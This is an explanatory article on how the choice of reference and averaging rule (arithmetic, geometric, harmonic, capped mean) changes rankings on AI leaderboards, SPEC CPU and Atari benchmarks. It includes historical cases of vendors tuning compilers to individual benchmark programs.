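# How normalized and reference-relative scores misrank AI models and invite gaming

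## What a normalized or reference-relative score is

A normalized score gives a test result relative to a reference, such as a human player, an expert's solution or another model. AI leaderboards, which are public rankings of models by test results, use such scores to combine results from many tasks into one number. Both the reference and the averaging method affect the ranking, sometimes including which model comes first.

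Leaderboards rescale raw results because they often come in units that can't sensibly be added. Suppose a suite includes a video game scored in points, a program timed in seconds and an exam marked in percent. A model with 12,000 points, 35 seconds and 71 percent would have a total of 12,106. Nearly all of that total comes from the game, and a slower program would raise it. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a manual for building country rankings from measures such as patents and years of schooling, therefore requires normalization before any aggregation, under the heading "Avoid adding up apples and oranges".

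*TML-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that do data science, has the same problem. Some of its competitions use a measure where higher is better, and others use prediction error, where lower is better. The benchmark flips the sign of the errors, then rescales the scores in each competition so that the worst model entered gets 0 and the best gets 1.

Many suites skip this step because all their tasks report something like percent correct. According to *Beyond Arrow* (2026), the usual practice is to rank models by the plain average of their task scores. That average depends on the scale of each task's scores, even when the units look alike. When *What are the best systems?* (2022) doubled the scores on one task in a simulation, the error in the ranking by averages rose above 90%, while a ranking based on the order of the models on each task did not change.

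### The basic terms

An aggregation rule is any procedure that turns per-task results into one score or ranking. The usual rules draw on a small vocabulary.

| Term | Meaning | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score | A model's result on one task, in that task's own unit | 20 points |
| Reference (also "baseline" or "anchor") | The human, program, solution or model that serves as the yardstick | A human scores 80 points |
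| Normalized score, one reference | Raw score divided by the reference's score | 20 / 80 = 0.25 |
| Normalized score, two references | Distance above the lower reference, divided by the gap between the two | (20 − 10) / (60 − 10) = 0.2 |
| Speedup | Old running time divided by new running time | 60 s / 30 s = 2 |
| Arithmetic mean | The sum divided by n | (2 + 0.5) / 2 = 1.25 |
| Geometric mean | The nth root of the product | √(2 × 0.5) = 1 |
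| Harmonic mean | n divided by the sum of reciprocals | 2 / (0.5 + 2) = 0.8 |
| Win rate | Share of tasks on which a model beats a given opponent, ties counting half | 5 wins and 2 ties in 10 tasks: 6 / 10 = 0.6 |
| Pool | The set of models entered on a leaderboard | 5 models, so 4 opponents each |
| Mean win rate | Win rate averaged over all other models in the pool | 0.6 and 0.8 against two rivals: 0.7 |

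The human-normalized score uses the two-reference formula with random play as the lower reference and a human player as the upper one, so 0 is random play and 1 is human level. Mean win rate is average rank on a different scale. *fev-bench* (2025), a benchmark for forecasting models, shows that in a pool of M models, mean win rate equals 1 − (average rank − 1) / (M − 1). For example, a model with an average rank of 2 among 5 has a mean win rate of 0.75.

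The three means can disagree badly. *Characterizing Computer Performance with a Single Number* (Smith, 1988) compares three computers on two programs that each perform 100 million arithmetic operations. Speed is in millions of operations per second, so higher is better.

| | Computer 1 | Computer 2 | Computer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time on program 1 | 1 s | 10 s | 20 s |
| Time on program 2 | 1,000 s | 100 s | 20 s |
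| Total time | 1,001 s | 110 s | 40 s |
| Arithmetic mean speed | 50.1 | 5.5 | 5.0 |
| Geometric mean speed | 3.2 | 3.2 | 5.0 |
| Harmonic mean speed | 0.2 | 1.8 | 5.0 |

Computer 1 is about ten times as fast as the others by the arithmetic mean, but it takes 25 times as long as computer 3 to finish both programs. When every program contains the same amount of work, the harmonic mean equals total operations divided by total seconds, so it agrees with total time. The geometric mean ties computers 1 and 2. The textbook supplement *Choosing the Right Mean* calculates, for the same running times, that this tie would be fair only if people ran the first program 100 times as often as the second.

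Smith advised adding up the times first and normalizing afterwards, if at all. That is sound when every task uses the same unit. It doesn't help when some tasks are scored in points and others in percentages, so most AI suites with mixed tasks have to normalize first and accept the consequences.

### Two models, each better than the other

Suppose model A scores 20 on one task and 40 on another, and model B scores 40 and 20. Higher is better. Both have a raw average of 30, and by symmetry there is no reason to prefer either.

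When A is the reference, B's ratios are 40/20 = 2 and 20/40 = 0.5, which average 1.25. A's ratios are both 1, so B leads by 25%. When B is the reference, A's ratios are 0.5 and 2, which average 1.25, and B's are both 1, so A leads by 25% even though neither model has changed.

If two models have positive scores a and b on each task, the mean of b/a across tasks times the mean of a/b is at least 1. To see why, let rᵢ be the ratio b/a on task i. With n tasks, the product of the two means is the sum of n² terms of the form rᵢ/rⱼ, divided by n². The n terms with i = j each equal 1. The rest form pairs rᵢ/rⱼ + rⱼ/rᵢ, and a positive number plus its reciprocal is at least 2. The sum is therefore at least n², so the product is at least 1. It equals 1 only when the ratio is the same on every task.

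So the two arithmetic means of ratios can both exceed 1, as they do above, but they can't both fall below it. If switching the reference changes the winner, each model loses when it is the reference if higher scores are better, and wins when it is the reference if lower scores are better, as with running times or errors.

Computer engineers have long known how to exploit this. In *Ratio Games*, a set of lecture slides on measuring computer performance, Jain (2013) explains that you can favor your own system by using it as the base if lower is better, or by using your opponent's if higher is better. One example compares the running times of two early microprocessors, the 6502 and the 8080. By total time, the 6502 is 4.7% slower. With the 8080 as the base it is 6% slower, and with itself as the base it is 1% faster. Jain also notes that if one system wins on every benchmark, the choice of base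 can't reverse the result, though it can change the margin. In one such case, the lead was 40%, 42% or 43%, depending on the base.

Statisticians found the same inequality in consumer prices. The Carli index, which dates from 1764, averages the ratios of new prices to old ones. If the price of bread doubles and that of milk halves, the index goes to 1.25. If both prices then return to their original levels, the index rises by another factor of 1.25, and the chained figure shows 56% inflation even though every price is back where it started. Diewert (2021), in *Elementary Indexes*, says the European Union's harmonized price index does not use the Carli formula because of this upward bias.

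Diewert also shows how far the arithmetic mean of the ratios exceeds their geometric mean. As a fraction of the arithmetic mean, the gap is roughly half the variance of the ratios after each is divided by that mean. If two models each lead by 5% on one of two benchmarks, the ratios are 1.05 and 1/1.05 and their arithmetic mean is 1.001, so the bias hardly matters. For ratios of 2 and 0.5, the arithmetic mean is 1.25. The bias is therefore worst on suites where models have very uneven strengths.

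The geometric mean avoids the contradiction. In the A and B example, it gives 1 with either reference, so A and B tie. *From Jumps to Signatures* (2026), a paper on models that predict when events will happen, explains that the reference's scores enter every model's result as the same factor, so they cancel in a comparison of two models. Under fairly mild conditions, the geometric mean is the only mean with this property.

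### A fixed reference sets the weights of the tasks

With A as the reference, a model that scores x on the first task and y on the second gets (x/20 + y/40) / 2. This is the weighted sum x/40 + y/80, so a point on the first task counts twice as much as a point on the second. With B as the reference, the weights swap. B wins under A's weights because they favour B's stronger task.

Taking the arithmetic mean of ratios to a fixed reference therefore weights the tasks, even if nobody intended it. The lower the reference's score on a task, the more that task counts. The OECD handbook makes a related point about composite indicators, that equal weighting is still a weighting and may disguise the lack of any basis for choosing one. The weights from a fixed reference treat a gain as large as the reference's own score as equally valuable on every task, which may be justified. But if a benchmark builder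 picks the reference because it was available, the weights are arbitrary.

With two references, a task carries more weight when the gap between them is narrower. *AgentHPOBench* (2026), which tests how well language-model agents tune the settings of a training run, limits this effect by clipping every task score to between −1 and 1. It calls the lower reference the baseline and the upper one the anchor. Suppose the baseline is 0.90, the anchor is 0.91 and an agent ends at 0.85. The unclipped score is −5, enough to cancel scores of 1 on five other tasks, and clipping raises it to −1. However, clipping also means that the score no longer distinguishes an agent that just reaches the anchor from one that goes far beyond it.

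### Three separate faults

Reference dependence means that the order of two models changes when only the reference changes. The A and B example is the simplest case.

Pool dependence means that the order of two models can change when a third model enters or leaves. The *TML-Bench* rule, which gives the worst model on each task 0 and the best 1, is pool-dependent. Suppose A scores 20 and 40 on two tasks, and B scores 40 and 20. With only these two models, each gets a 0 and a 1, for an average of 0.5. If a weak model that scores 0 and 20 joins them, the range on the first task becomes 0 to 40, so A gets 0.5 and B gets 1. The range on the second task is still 20 to 40, so A gets 1 and B gets 0. A now leads by 0.75 to 0.5. If the weak model had scored 20 and 0 instead, it would still finish last, but B would lead by the same margin.

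*An Approach to Multiple Comparison Benchmark Evaluations that is Stable Under Manipulation* (2023) points out that a model's average rank depends on the results of every other model in the comparison. Mean win rate must depend on them too, since it puts models in the same order. A win rate against one fixed opponent doesn't depend on the other models, but the order may change with the choice of opponent.

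The third fault is that a score can reward developers for something other than ability. With A as the reference, a point on the first task adds 0.025 to the average and a point on the second adds 0.0125. If both points take the same effort, a developer who wants a higher rank will work on the first task, regardless of what users need. This may still be honest work, whereas gaming means raising a score without improving the ability it is meant to measure. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) describe the most direct form of gaming, training a model on the benchmark's own data. They compare a developer who picks tasks to train on with someone who picks voters to bribe, and they note that leaderboard rank is correlated with commercial adoption, which gives developers a financial incentive to game.

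An aggregation rule can avoid the first two faults and still have this one. The geometric mean of ratios ranks models the same way whichever reference is used, but a rise from 1 to 2 percent on one task increases it exactly as much as a rise from 40 to 80 percent on another. In probability forecasting, some relative scores even let forecasters expect a better result by reporting probabilities they don't believe.

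### The Beam report

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) shows how a developer uses such a score. To compare versions of its Beam model during development, the company picked two references for each evaluation: a lower one, which it aimed to meet or exceed, and a stronger one as the current target. If f and h are the scores of the lower and upper references, a raw score s becomes (s − f) / (h − f). The company averaged these normalized scores without clipping them, first within categories such as safety or instruction-following, then across categories.

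Reflection AI replaced the upper references with stronger models during development, and it warns that aggregate scores are directly comparable only when they use the same references. Suppose a category has two evaluations, each with a lower reference of 50 and an upper reference of 70. Version V scores 66 and 56, and version W scores 56 and 64, so V's normalized average is 0.55 and W's is 0.50. If a stronger model then raises the upper reference on the first evaluation to 90, V's average drops to 0.35 and W's to 0.425, which puts W ahead.

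The company sensibly held its references fixed within any one aggregate and used raw scores for comparisons on a single benchmark. However, its confidence intervals leave out any uncertainty about the references themselves. The overall score was also a target for hill-climbing, the practice of trying changes and keeping those that raise a number. Within one category, a one-point gain on an evaluation whose references are 2 points apart raises the overall score 20 times as much as a one-point gain on an evaluation whose references are 40 points apart, so hill-climbing will tend to favour changes that help on the first.

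## SPEC CPU: a suite scored by the geometric mean

Computer engineers encountered reference dependence decades before anyone ranked AI models, and they still disagree about how to fix it. Their main example is SPEC CPU, a collection of programs that hardware companies use to compare processors and compilers, which translate source code into processor instructions. The Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), a non-profit whose members include vendors, universities and researchers, published the first version in 1989. According to SPEC's overview of the current version, a program's score is a reference machine's running time divided by the tested machine's. The overall score is the geometric mean of these ratios.

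### Three processors, three winners

*How Not to Lie with Statistics* (Fleming and Wallace, 1986) makes the classic case for the geometric mean. It compares three processors, R, M and Z, on five programs. The table shows the running times in seconds, then the means of those times after dividing them by each processor's times in turn. Lower is better in every row.

| | R | M | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
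| Program E | 417 | 244 | 134 |
| Program F | 83 | 70 | 70 |
| Program H | 66 | 153 | 135 |
| Program I | 39,449 | 33,527 | 66,000 |
| Program K | 772 | 368 | 369 |
| Total | 40,787 | 34,362 | 66,708 |
| Arithmetic mean, R as reference | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.07 |
| Arithmetic mean, M as reference | 1.32 | 1.00 | 1.08 |
| Arithmetic mean, Z as reference | 1.50 | 1.09 | 1.00 |
| Geometric mean, R as reference | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
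| Geometric mean, M as reference | 1.17 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

By the arithmetic mean, whichever processor serves as the reference ranks first. Each of the three vendors could therefore win by following Jain's advice for ratio games, which is to use your own system as the base when lower is better. The geometric mean ranks Z first, about 1% ahead of M, with any reference.

Z has the best geometric mean but is by far the slowest at finishing all five programs. It takes 94% more time than M and 64% more than R.

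The totals are also flawed, because program I takes up between 97 and 99 percent of each one, so ranking by total time amounts to ranking by program I. On the other four programs together, Z is the fastest, with 708 seconds against 835 for M and 1,338 for R. The length of a benchmark program often depends on an arbitrary choice of input. If program I had used an input that ran in a three-hundredth of the time, Z would have had the lowest total too, at 928 seconds against M's 947.

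### Why the geometric mean is the only candidate

Fleming and Wallace also proved that a mean with three particular properties must be the geometric mean. Write f(x₁, …, xₙ) for the mean of n positive numbers. The properties are:

- **Reflexive:** the mean of n copies of x is x.
- **Symmetric:** the order of the numbers makes no difference.
- **Multiplicative:** f(x₁y₁, …, xₙyₙ) = f(x₁, …, xₙ) × f(y₁, …, yₙ).

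The third property makes the comparison between two machines independent of the reference. Let a and b be the machines' lists of running times, and r the reference's list. Multiplying the ratios a/r by r gives back a, so f(a/r) × f(r) = f(a). Likewise, f(b/r) × f(r) = f(b). Dividing the first equation by the second cancels f(r) and leaves f(a/r) / f(b/r) = f(a) / f(b).

The proof takes three steps:

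1. Write the list (x₁, …, xₙ) as the product of n simpler lists: (x₁, 1, …, 1), then (1, x₂, 1, …, 1), and so on. Because f is multiplicative, the mean of the original list is the product of the means of the simpler ones.
2. Because f is symmetric, it doesn't matter where in a simple list the number stands. Each of these means therefore depends only on that number. Call it g(x). Then f(x₁, …, xₙ) = g(x₁) × g(x₂) × … × g(xₙ).
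3. Set all the numbers equal to x. Because f is reflexive, g(x) multiplied by itself n times must equal x, so g(x) is the nth root of x. The mean is then the nth root of the product x₁x₂…xₙ, which is the geometric mean.

The proof holds whatever the numbers measure. Anyone who wants the ratio between two machines' average scores to stay the same under every reference, and who treats all programs alike, has to use the geometric mean. But that ratio may not correspond to anything a computer buyer cares about, and this was Smith's criticism.

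### "Consistently wrong"

Smith granted in 1988 that the geometric mean is consistent across references, but called it "consistently wrong". Smith's argument assumes that the ultimate measure of a machine's performance is the time it needs for a specified amount of computation. Smith used an example from Fleming and Wallace's own article, with three machines, X, Y and Z (a different Z from the one above), and a workload of two programs in unequal shares.

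| | Weight | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program 1, time | 0.6 | 20 | 10 | 40 |
| Program 2, time | 0.4 | 40 | 80 | 20 |
| Weighted arithmetic mean | | 28 | 38 | 32 |
| Weighted geometric mean | | 26.4 | 23.0 | 30.3 |

Y is the slowest machine by weighted time but the fastest by geometric mean. Compared with X, it halves the time on program 1 and doubles it on program 2. The geometric mean treats halving and doubling as equal and opposite, and program 1 has the larger weight, so Y comes out 13% ahead of X. In actual time, Y saves 10 units on program 1 and loses 40 on program 2, which become 6 and 16 after weighting.

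Smith's advice to normalize only after adding up works here. Dividing the totals 28, 38 and 32 by X's total gives 1.00, 1.36 and 1.14. Dividing by Y's or Z's total changes the numbers but not their order or proportions, since all three are divided by the same number. Comparisons of total time therefore don't depend on the reference either. The proof doesn't apply to total time because it covers only means of ratios. Total time is computed from the raw times, which can't be recovered from the ratios alone.

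The two papers have more in common than their tone suggests. As Smith acknowledges, Fleming and Wallace also had a rule in favour of adding up raw times, and they illustrated it with this same example. The disagreement is over how often a total is useful.

### What each side assumes

Smith assumes that the suite represents a known workload. If someone has measured how much of each kind of program a computing centre runs, the weighted total is the only average that predicts how long the centre's work will take.

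Nematallah (2026), in *One Mean Can't Rule Them All*, replies that benchmark suites aren't workloads. On one server, SPEC's Perl benchmark takes 503 seconds and its video-encoding benchmark takes 113, but nobody believes that Perl is 4.5 times as important as video encoding. Nematallah argues that because run times don't indicate importance, a given percentage improvement should count equally on every program, and that only the geometric mean has this property. On this view, Smith was wrong to assume that all the programs run back to back.

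That is a fair objection to an unweighted total, as the R, M and Z example shows. It is a weaker objection to Smith's weighted version, which requires knowing only the mix of programs, not a particular schedule. But a benchmark publisher usually doesn't know the mix. SPEC tells buyers that the ideal test is their own application with their own workload, and that no standard benchmark can replace it.

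The geometric mean doesn't avoid the need for a mix either. *Choosing the Right Mean* points out that, in general, no workload for three or more computers matches the performance that their geometric means suggest. Smith's three computers are an example. The workload that makes the first two tie has a hundred runs of program 1 for each run of program 2, and both take 1,100 seconds to finish it. The third takes 20 seconds on either program, so it needs 2,020 seconds and is the slowest, although the geometric mean puts it well ahead.

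John Mashey, one of SPEC's founders, offered a statistical defence of the geometric mean. According to *Confusion by All Means* (Iqbal and John, 2010), he treated the programs in a suite as a sample from a larger population. If the logarithms of the performance ratios in that population follow a bell curve, the geometric mean of the sample estimates the ratio on a typical program. This gives the geometric mean a meaning, though a modest one, because a machine can be faster on the typical program and still take longer over a year's work. The defence also requires something like random sampling, but SPEC chose the programs for its latest version by inviting submissions. It considered 33 candidates in that search and kept 24.

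Nematallah keeps Mashey's conclusion but rejects the reasoning. Nematallah argues that a buyer comparing two machines isn't estimating an expected value, so the distribution of the ratios is irrelevant. The buyer only has to decide which changes should count as equal. Someone who cares about percentage changes should use the geometric mean, and someone who cares about seconds saved should add up the seconds. This framing is useful, but it leaves each reader to decide which of the two to care about, which can't be determined mathematically.

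The same decision can determine whether an AI tool appears to save time. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a paper on measuring AI time savings, constructs a case in which a tool slows people down on most tasks but speeds them up on the longest ones. Tasks take 10.5% longer with the tool by the geometric mean of the time ratios, but total hours fall by 10.4%. Both figures are correct, but an employer paying for the hours should want the change in total hours.

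### Eeckhout's case for the harmonic mean

Lieven Eeckhout reopened the argument in 2024 with *R.I.P. Geomean Speedup*, which recommends an "equal-work (or equal-time) harmonic mean speedup instead". For example, suppose two programs each take 1 second on the old machine, and the new machine runs one twice as fast and the other at half the speed. The geometric mean of the speedups, 2 and 0.5, is 1, which implies no change in speed. But the two programs together now take 2.5 seconds instead of 2. The harmonic mean is 0.8, which is the old total time divided by the new one.

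This is the equal-time version, in which every program takes equally long on the old machine. If n programs take 1 second each on that machine and their speedups are s₁ to sₙ, the new total is 1/s₁ + … + 1/sₙ seconds. The overall speedup is n divided by that sum, which is the harmonic mean of the speedups. In the equal-work version, every program contains the same amount of work, and the speedup is the ratio of the total times for that work. Two leaderboards for AI coding agents, GSO and SWE-fficiency, also summarize speedups with harmonic means.

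The equal-time harmonic mean of speedups depends on the choice of reference machine, which is the problem the geometric mean was meant to fix. It equals 1 divided by the arithmetic mean of the normalized times, so both means rank the processors in the same order. In Fleming and Wallace's example, that arithmetic mean puts R first when R is the reference and M first when M is the reference.

This does little harm when an engineer compares a new design with the one it replaces, because there is only one natural baseline and a workload that spends equal time on each program on the old machine is easy to describe. *Choosing the Right Mean* recommends the same weighting as a fallback when nobody has measured the real mix. But in a public ranking of many vendors' machines, the choice of baseline can determine which machine ranks first. The equal-work version avoids this problem because the amount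 of work in each program doesn't depend on the baseline machine.

The choice of mean can change which of two machines ranks higher, though some engineers have argued that it hardly matters in practice. Nematallah compared the arithmetic and harmonic means of SPEC results for over 9,000 machines and found that they correlate strongly. But one Supermicro server has a slightly higher arithmetic mean than an NEC server, while the NEC server's harmonic mean is 19% higher. Nematallah also reports that most papers at a leading computer architecture conference in 2023 didn't state how the results were averaged.

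### matrix300

The dispute so far has been about honest measurements. SPEC soon learned what happens when vendors work on the score itself.

The first SPEC suite had ten programs, one of which, matrix300, only multiplied matrices. According to the textbook supplement *In More Depth: The Difficulty with Kernel Benchmarks*, it spent 99% of its running time in a single line of code, and several companies bought or developed special compiler technology to speed up that line. The technique, called blocking, rearranges the multiplication so that the processor works on pieces of the matrices small enough to fit in the cache, a fast memory close to the processor. The processor then rarely has to wait for main memory.

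Results for an IBM workstation from 1991 show the effect. With the enhanced compiler, matrix300 ran more than 9 times as fast as with the standard one. Its ratio to the reference machine, a VAX-11/780, reached 729.8, while the ratios for the other programs ranged from just over 30 to just over 140. The enhanced compiler also sped up nasa7, which likewise consists of small numerical routines, but made essentially no difference to the other eight programs. SPEC had included matrix300 to exercise the memory system, which the optimized version hardly used.

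How much this raised the suite's score depends on the averaging rule. In a simple example, all ten programs start with the same ratio and one then becomes 9 times as fast.

| Rule applied to the ten ratios | Rise in the overall score | Largest possible rise from one program |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 80% | No limit |
| Geometric mean | 25% | No limit |
| Harmonic mean | 10% | 11% |

Making matrix300 nine times faster multiplies the geometric mean of the ten programs by the tenth root of 9, or about 1.246. A buyer who saw this 25% higher score would have found most programs running no faster than before. The arithmetic mean would have risen far more. The harmonic mean would have limited the increase, because even an infinitely fast matrix300 would leave the other nine programs to run.

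Nematallah treats the lack of a limit as an advantage of the geometric mean, since every further improvement still raises the score. That is reasonable when every improvement is real, but it also means that a team can always gain more from the program that is easiest to exploit. Doubling the speed of any one program in ten raises the score by 7%, however long that program runs. A compiler team that wants a higher score will therefore look for the program whose speed is easiest to double, and a program that spends 99% of its time in one line is an obvious candidate.

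Scoring by total time would not necessarily have done better, because the gain from exploiting a program would then depend on how long that program runs. An exercise in the same supplement assumes that matrix300 took a fifth of the suite's running time. A ninefold speedup would then have made the whole suite 22% faster, nearly as large a gain as under the geometric mean.

SPEC dropped matrix300 from its next suite in 1992. Gee, Hill and colleagues (1993), in *Cache Performance of the SPEC92 Benchmark Suite*, wrote that its very high results had forced the decision. They also wrote that some system developers were tuning their designs to SPEC programs even where this might slow down more realistic work, and that compiler writers were concentrating on the most frequently executed loops of particular benchmarks.

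### What SPEC does now

SPEC (2026) announced the current version in May 2026, with 52 benchmarks, up from 43. The benchmarks form four suites of 12 to 14 programs, each with its own scores. The reference machine is a Lenovo server with a processor from 2019. It took 37,556 seconds to run one of the programs, which plays Othello, so a machine that takes 2,956 seconds scores 12.7 on that program. The choice of reference machine cancels out of any comparison, as SPEC notes. Nematallah therefore calls it superfluous, which is right for ranking purposes.

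Since the averaging rule doesn't stop vendors from tuning for individual programs, SPEC relies on rules of conduct. One set covers flags, the options a user passes to a compiler. The IBM results on matrix300 and nasa7 depended on special flags for those two programs. The practice spread, and by 1993 one vendor was setting 18 parameters for a single program and choosing different flags for each of the 20 programs in the suite.

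SPEC's current rules require every published result to include a "base" score, for which the tester uses the same compiler and flags for all programs in a suite that are written in the same language. The main exceptions are flags that a program needs to run on a given system and some settings for multithreaded programs. Testers may add a "peak" score, for which they tune each program separately. For both scores, the rules forbid optimization flags that contain the name of a benchmark's source file, variable or subroutine.

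The base score rules out the most direct version of the matrix300 trick, in which a vendor switches on an optimization for one program and leaves it off for the rest. A compiler could still contain code that recognizes a benchmark without any flag, so SPEC also bans "benchmark specials", methods that are "artificially or narrowly tuned to a SPEC benchmark".

The rules give two objective tests. A method is a benchmark special if, for example, the compiler recognizes a SPEC program by its name, or if the method depends on information that could only have come from a SPEC benchmark. A method is not a special if it makes some part of an independently written, real-world program more than 1.75% faster, measured by comparing the medians of ten runs with and without it. If a method meets both tests or neither, further criteria apply, such as whether it could reasonably take effect in a real program.

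A case from 2024 shows why SPEC wants such tests. SPEC ruled that an Intel compiler had used advance knowledge of the code and data of xalancbmk, a benchmark that processes XML documents. ServeTheHome's *Over 2000 SPEC CPU 2017 Results Flagged for Compiler Optimization* reproduces SPEC's notice, which describes "a transformation that has narrow applicability". SPEC attached the notice to more than 2,600 published results, mostly from machines with Intel's fourth-generation Xeon server processors, according to Tom's Hardware's *Industry group invalidates 2,600 official Intel CPU benchmarks*.

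SPEC had published all of those results before it made the ruling. It states in its rules that it has no independent auditor and assumes that testers are honest, though it requires results to be reproducible and encourages peer review. In a suite of ten programs, like the one that contained xalancbmk, doubling the speed of one program raises the overall score by 7%, which can be enough to change how competing servers rank.

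Blocking itself would probably pass today's tests, because many real programs multiply matrices. If a compiler applied it under general flags and made one program 9 times as fast, the result would be allowed even in the base score and would raise the geometric mean of a suite of 12 to 14 programs by 17 to 20%. The main protection against this is the choice of programs. Most of the current programs come from real applications, and the largest, a C compiler, has 3.8 million lines of code, so a vendor can't speed it up much by optimizing a single line. But the suites also include a fluid-dynamics program of about a thousand lines.

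When a program proves too easy to exploit, SPEC reserves the right to remove it, change the metric, republish old results under the new metric or require new tests. More often, it replaces the whole suite. This limits how long any one trick works, but it interrupts the record of progress, because SPEC offers no formula for converting 2017 scores into 2026 scores. To compare an old machine with a new one, a vendor has to run the new programs on both.

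## Atari: scores relative to a human player

Researchers who train AI agents to play Atari games compare them with a person, much as SPEC compares every machine with a reference server. Their usual test bed is the Arcade Learning Environment, software that lets an agent play games written for the Atari 2600, a console from 1977. The agents use reinforcement learning, trying out actions and coming to favour those that earn more points. Many papers report results on either 57 games or a subset of 26. Raw scores differ in scale from game to game, with Pong ending between −21 and 21 and Chopper Command scores going up to 999,900.

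The human-normalized score puts all the games on one scale:

(agent − random) / (human − random)

Papers often write a score of 1 as 100%. The human reference scores come from professional play. Mnih and colleagues published them in 2015 with the Deep Q-Network, an early agent that reached human level on many of the games. Researchers still rely on these scores. For example, *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (Lu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) uses them to normalize results on 26 games.

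### What a point is worth

One extra point in a game raises the average normalized score over n games by 1 / (n × (human − random)). In Breakout, the human scored 30.5 and random play scored 1.7, a gap of 28.8 points. In Seaquest, the gap is 41,986 points. A point in Breakout therefore counts about 1,460 times as much as a point in Seaquest.

Normalizing is meant to produce some difference of this kind, because Seaquest awards far more points than Breakout. But the formula has no upper limit, which becomes a problem above human level. An agent that improves from 30.5 to 400 in Breakout gains 369.5 / 28.8 = 12.8 in normalized score, while going from random play to human level in any game gains 1. This one improvement therefore adds as much to a 26-game mean as bringing about 13 games, half the suite, from random play to human level.

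Real agents have profiles like this. Lu and colleagues retrained several published agents, including one called Simulus. Five of its 26 results show the spread:

| Game | Random | Human | Simulus | Human-normalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | 0.1 | 12.1 | 97.0 | 8.08 |
| Breakout | 1.7 | 30.5 | 161.5 | 5.55 |
| Pong | −20.7 | 14.6 | 20.8 | 1.18 |
| Seaquest | 68.4 | 42,054.7 | 1,750 | 0.04 |
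| Private Eye | 24.9 | 69,571.3 | 100 | 0.001 |

Simulus scores below the human player on 13 of the 26 games, although its mean score relative to the human is 1.73, where 1 matches the human. Boxing and Breakout account for 30% of the total across all 26 games, while those 13 games together account for 5%.

Gruslys, Dabney and colleagues (2017) write in *The Reactor* that the mean human-normalized score gives more weight to games that computers are good at and humans are bad at. They estimate that ten such games, including Breakout, can explain more than half of the variance between algorithms on the full set of 57.

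The geometric mean, which makes SPEC's choice of reference harmless, doesn't work for these Atari scores. An agent that only matches random play in one game scores 0 on it, which makes its overall mean 0, and an agent that does worse than random gets a negative score.

### The Zaxxon warning

*The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) introduced the Atari test bed and compared five ways of describing the game to a learning agent. One of its normalized scores was relative to 37 very simple programs, such as one that repeats a single action throughout the game. The worst of these programs got 0 and the best got 1.

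In the shooting game Zaxxon, the best simple program scored 2 points and a method called LSH scored 3,365. On a scale where 1 means matching the best simple program, LSH's normalized score was nearly 1,700. That one result adds about 31 to LSH's average over 55 games. Bellemare and colleagues noted that LSH looked far superior by the average entirely because of Zaxxon.

Game by game, LSH was one of the weaker methods. Against BASS, a method that records which colours appear where on the screen, it was significantly better on 17 games and significantly worse on 36. Two of the other three methods also beat it on more games than they lost to it.

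Bellemare and colleagues were wary of human references too. People often play without trying to maximize their score, and they bring knowledge that an agent doesn't have. The choice of person also matters greatly. Their human player was a beginner who had never played an Atari game and averaged 156 points in Seaquest, while the professional in the 2015 figures averaged 42,054.7. BASS scored 665, which puts it at 11.6 times human level by the beginner's standard and 1.4% of human level by the professional's. Differences in test conditions may explain part of this 800-fold gap, but they are unlikely to explain all of it.

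### Three agents, three orders

In *Agent57* (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020), the top-ranked agent depends on the averaging rule. The paper presents the first agent to beat the human reference on all 57 games. Its results table compares that agent with earlier ones, including R2D2 and MuZero, which plans ahead using a learned model of the game. One rule, the capped mean, turns every score above 1 into 1 and every score below 0 into 0 before averaging.

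| | Agent57 | R2D2 | MuZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4,766% | 4,622% | 5,662% |
| Median | 1,933% | 1,936% | 2,382% |
| Capped mean | 100% | 94.3% | 89.9% |
| Games above human level | 57 | 52 | 51 |
| 30th percentile | 615% | 529% | 503% |
| 5th percentile | 117% | 50% | 0.03% |

MuZero is first by the mean and the median but last by the capped mean. Agent57 is second by the mean, third by the median and first by the capped mean. (Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues write that Agent57's median is higher than R2D2's, but their table has R2D2 ahead by 0.1%, which is too little to matter.)

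MuZero's human-normalized score in Beam Rider was 27,469%. An agent that exactly matched the human player in all 57 games would total only 5,700% across them. In Venture, where points are hard to find, MuZero did no better than random play.

Skiing has the opposite problem. Random play scores −17,098, the human scored −4,337, and the best possible result is −3,272, so a perfect player would get only 108%. Going from random to perfect play adds 1.9 percentage points to a 57-game mean that is already in the thousands of percent, which gives a team trying to raise that mean little reason to work on Skiing. The capped mean does give teams a reason to work on it. Agent57 passed the human on 51 games within its first 5 billion frames of play but needed 78 billion frames, or about 41 years at the console's normal speed, to do so in Skiing.

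Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues argue that the capped mean describes general performance better because it emphasizes the games where an agent is below human level. That is a fair argument if the claim is about generality, but the capped mean also ranks their own agent, Agent57, first. By the mean and the median, Agent57 loses even to another agent in the same paper, their own improved version of R2D2. They published the game-by-game scores of the agents they ran, so readers can rank those agents by a different measure.

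### What each remedy hides

Simulus scores above human level under two of the rules and below it under the other two. Its mean is 1.73, its interquartile mean (described below) is 1.11, its median is 0.75 and its capped mean is 0.58.

The capped mean does not measure differences above human level. Two agents that both beat the human on every game tie at 100%, even if one scores a hundred times as much as the other. Fan (2021) makes this objection to the claims for Agent57 in *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari*. The cap also makes the human score more important, because agents get no credit for points above it.

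The median hides how well an agent does on its best and worst games. Gruslys and colleagues give the example of Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which many agents never score. Medians at the time were between 1 and 2.5, so an agent that scored 2,500 points there got no more credit than one that scored 0, since both scores were below human level and therefore below the median. In one of their comparisons, their agent Reactor had a higher median than another agent, Rainbow (1.65 against 1.53), but Rainbow had the better average rank across the 57 games (4.18 against 4.58). Average rank gives every game the same weight, though it depends on which agents are compared.

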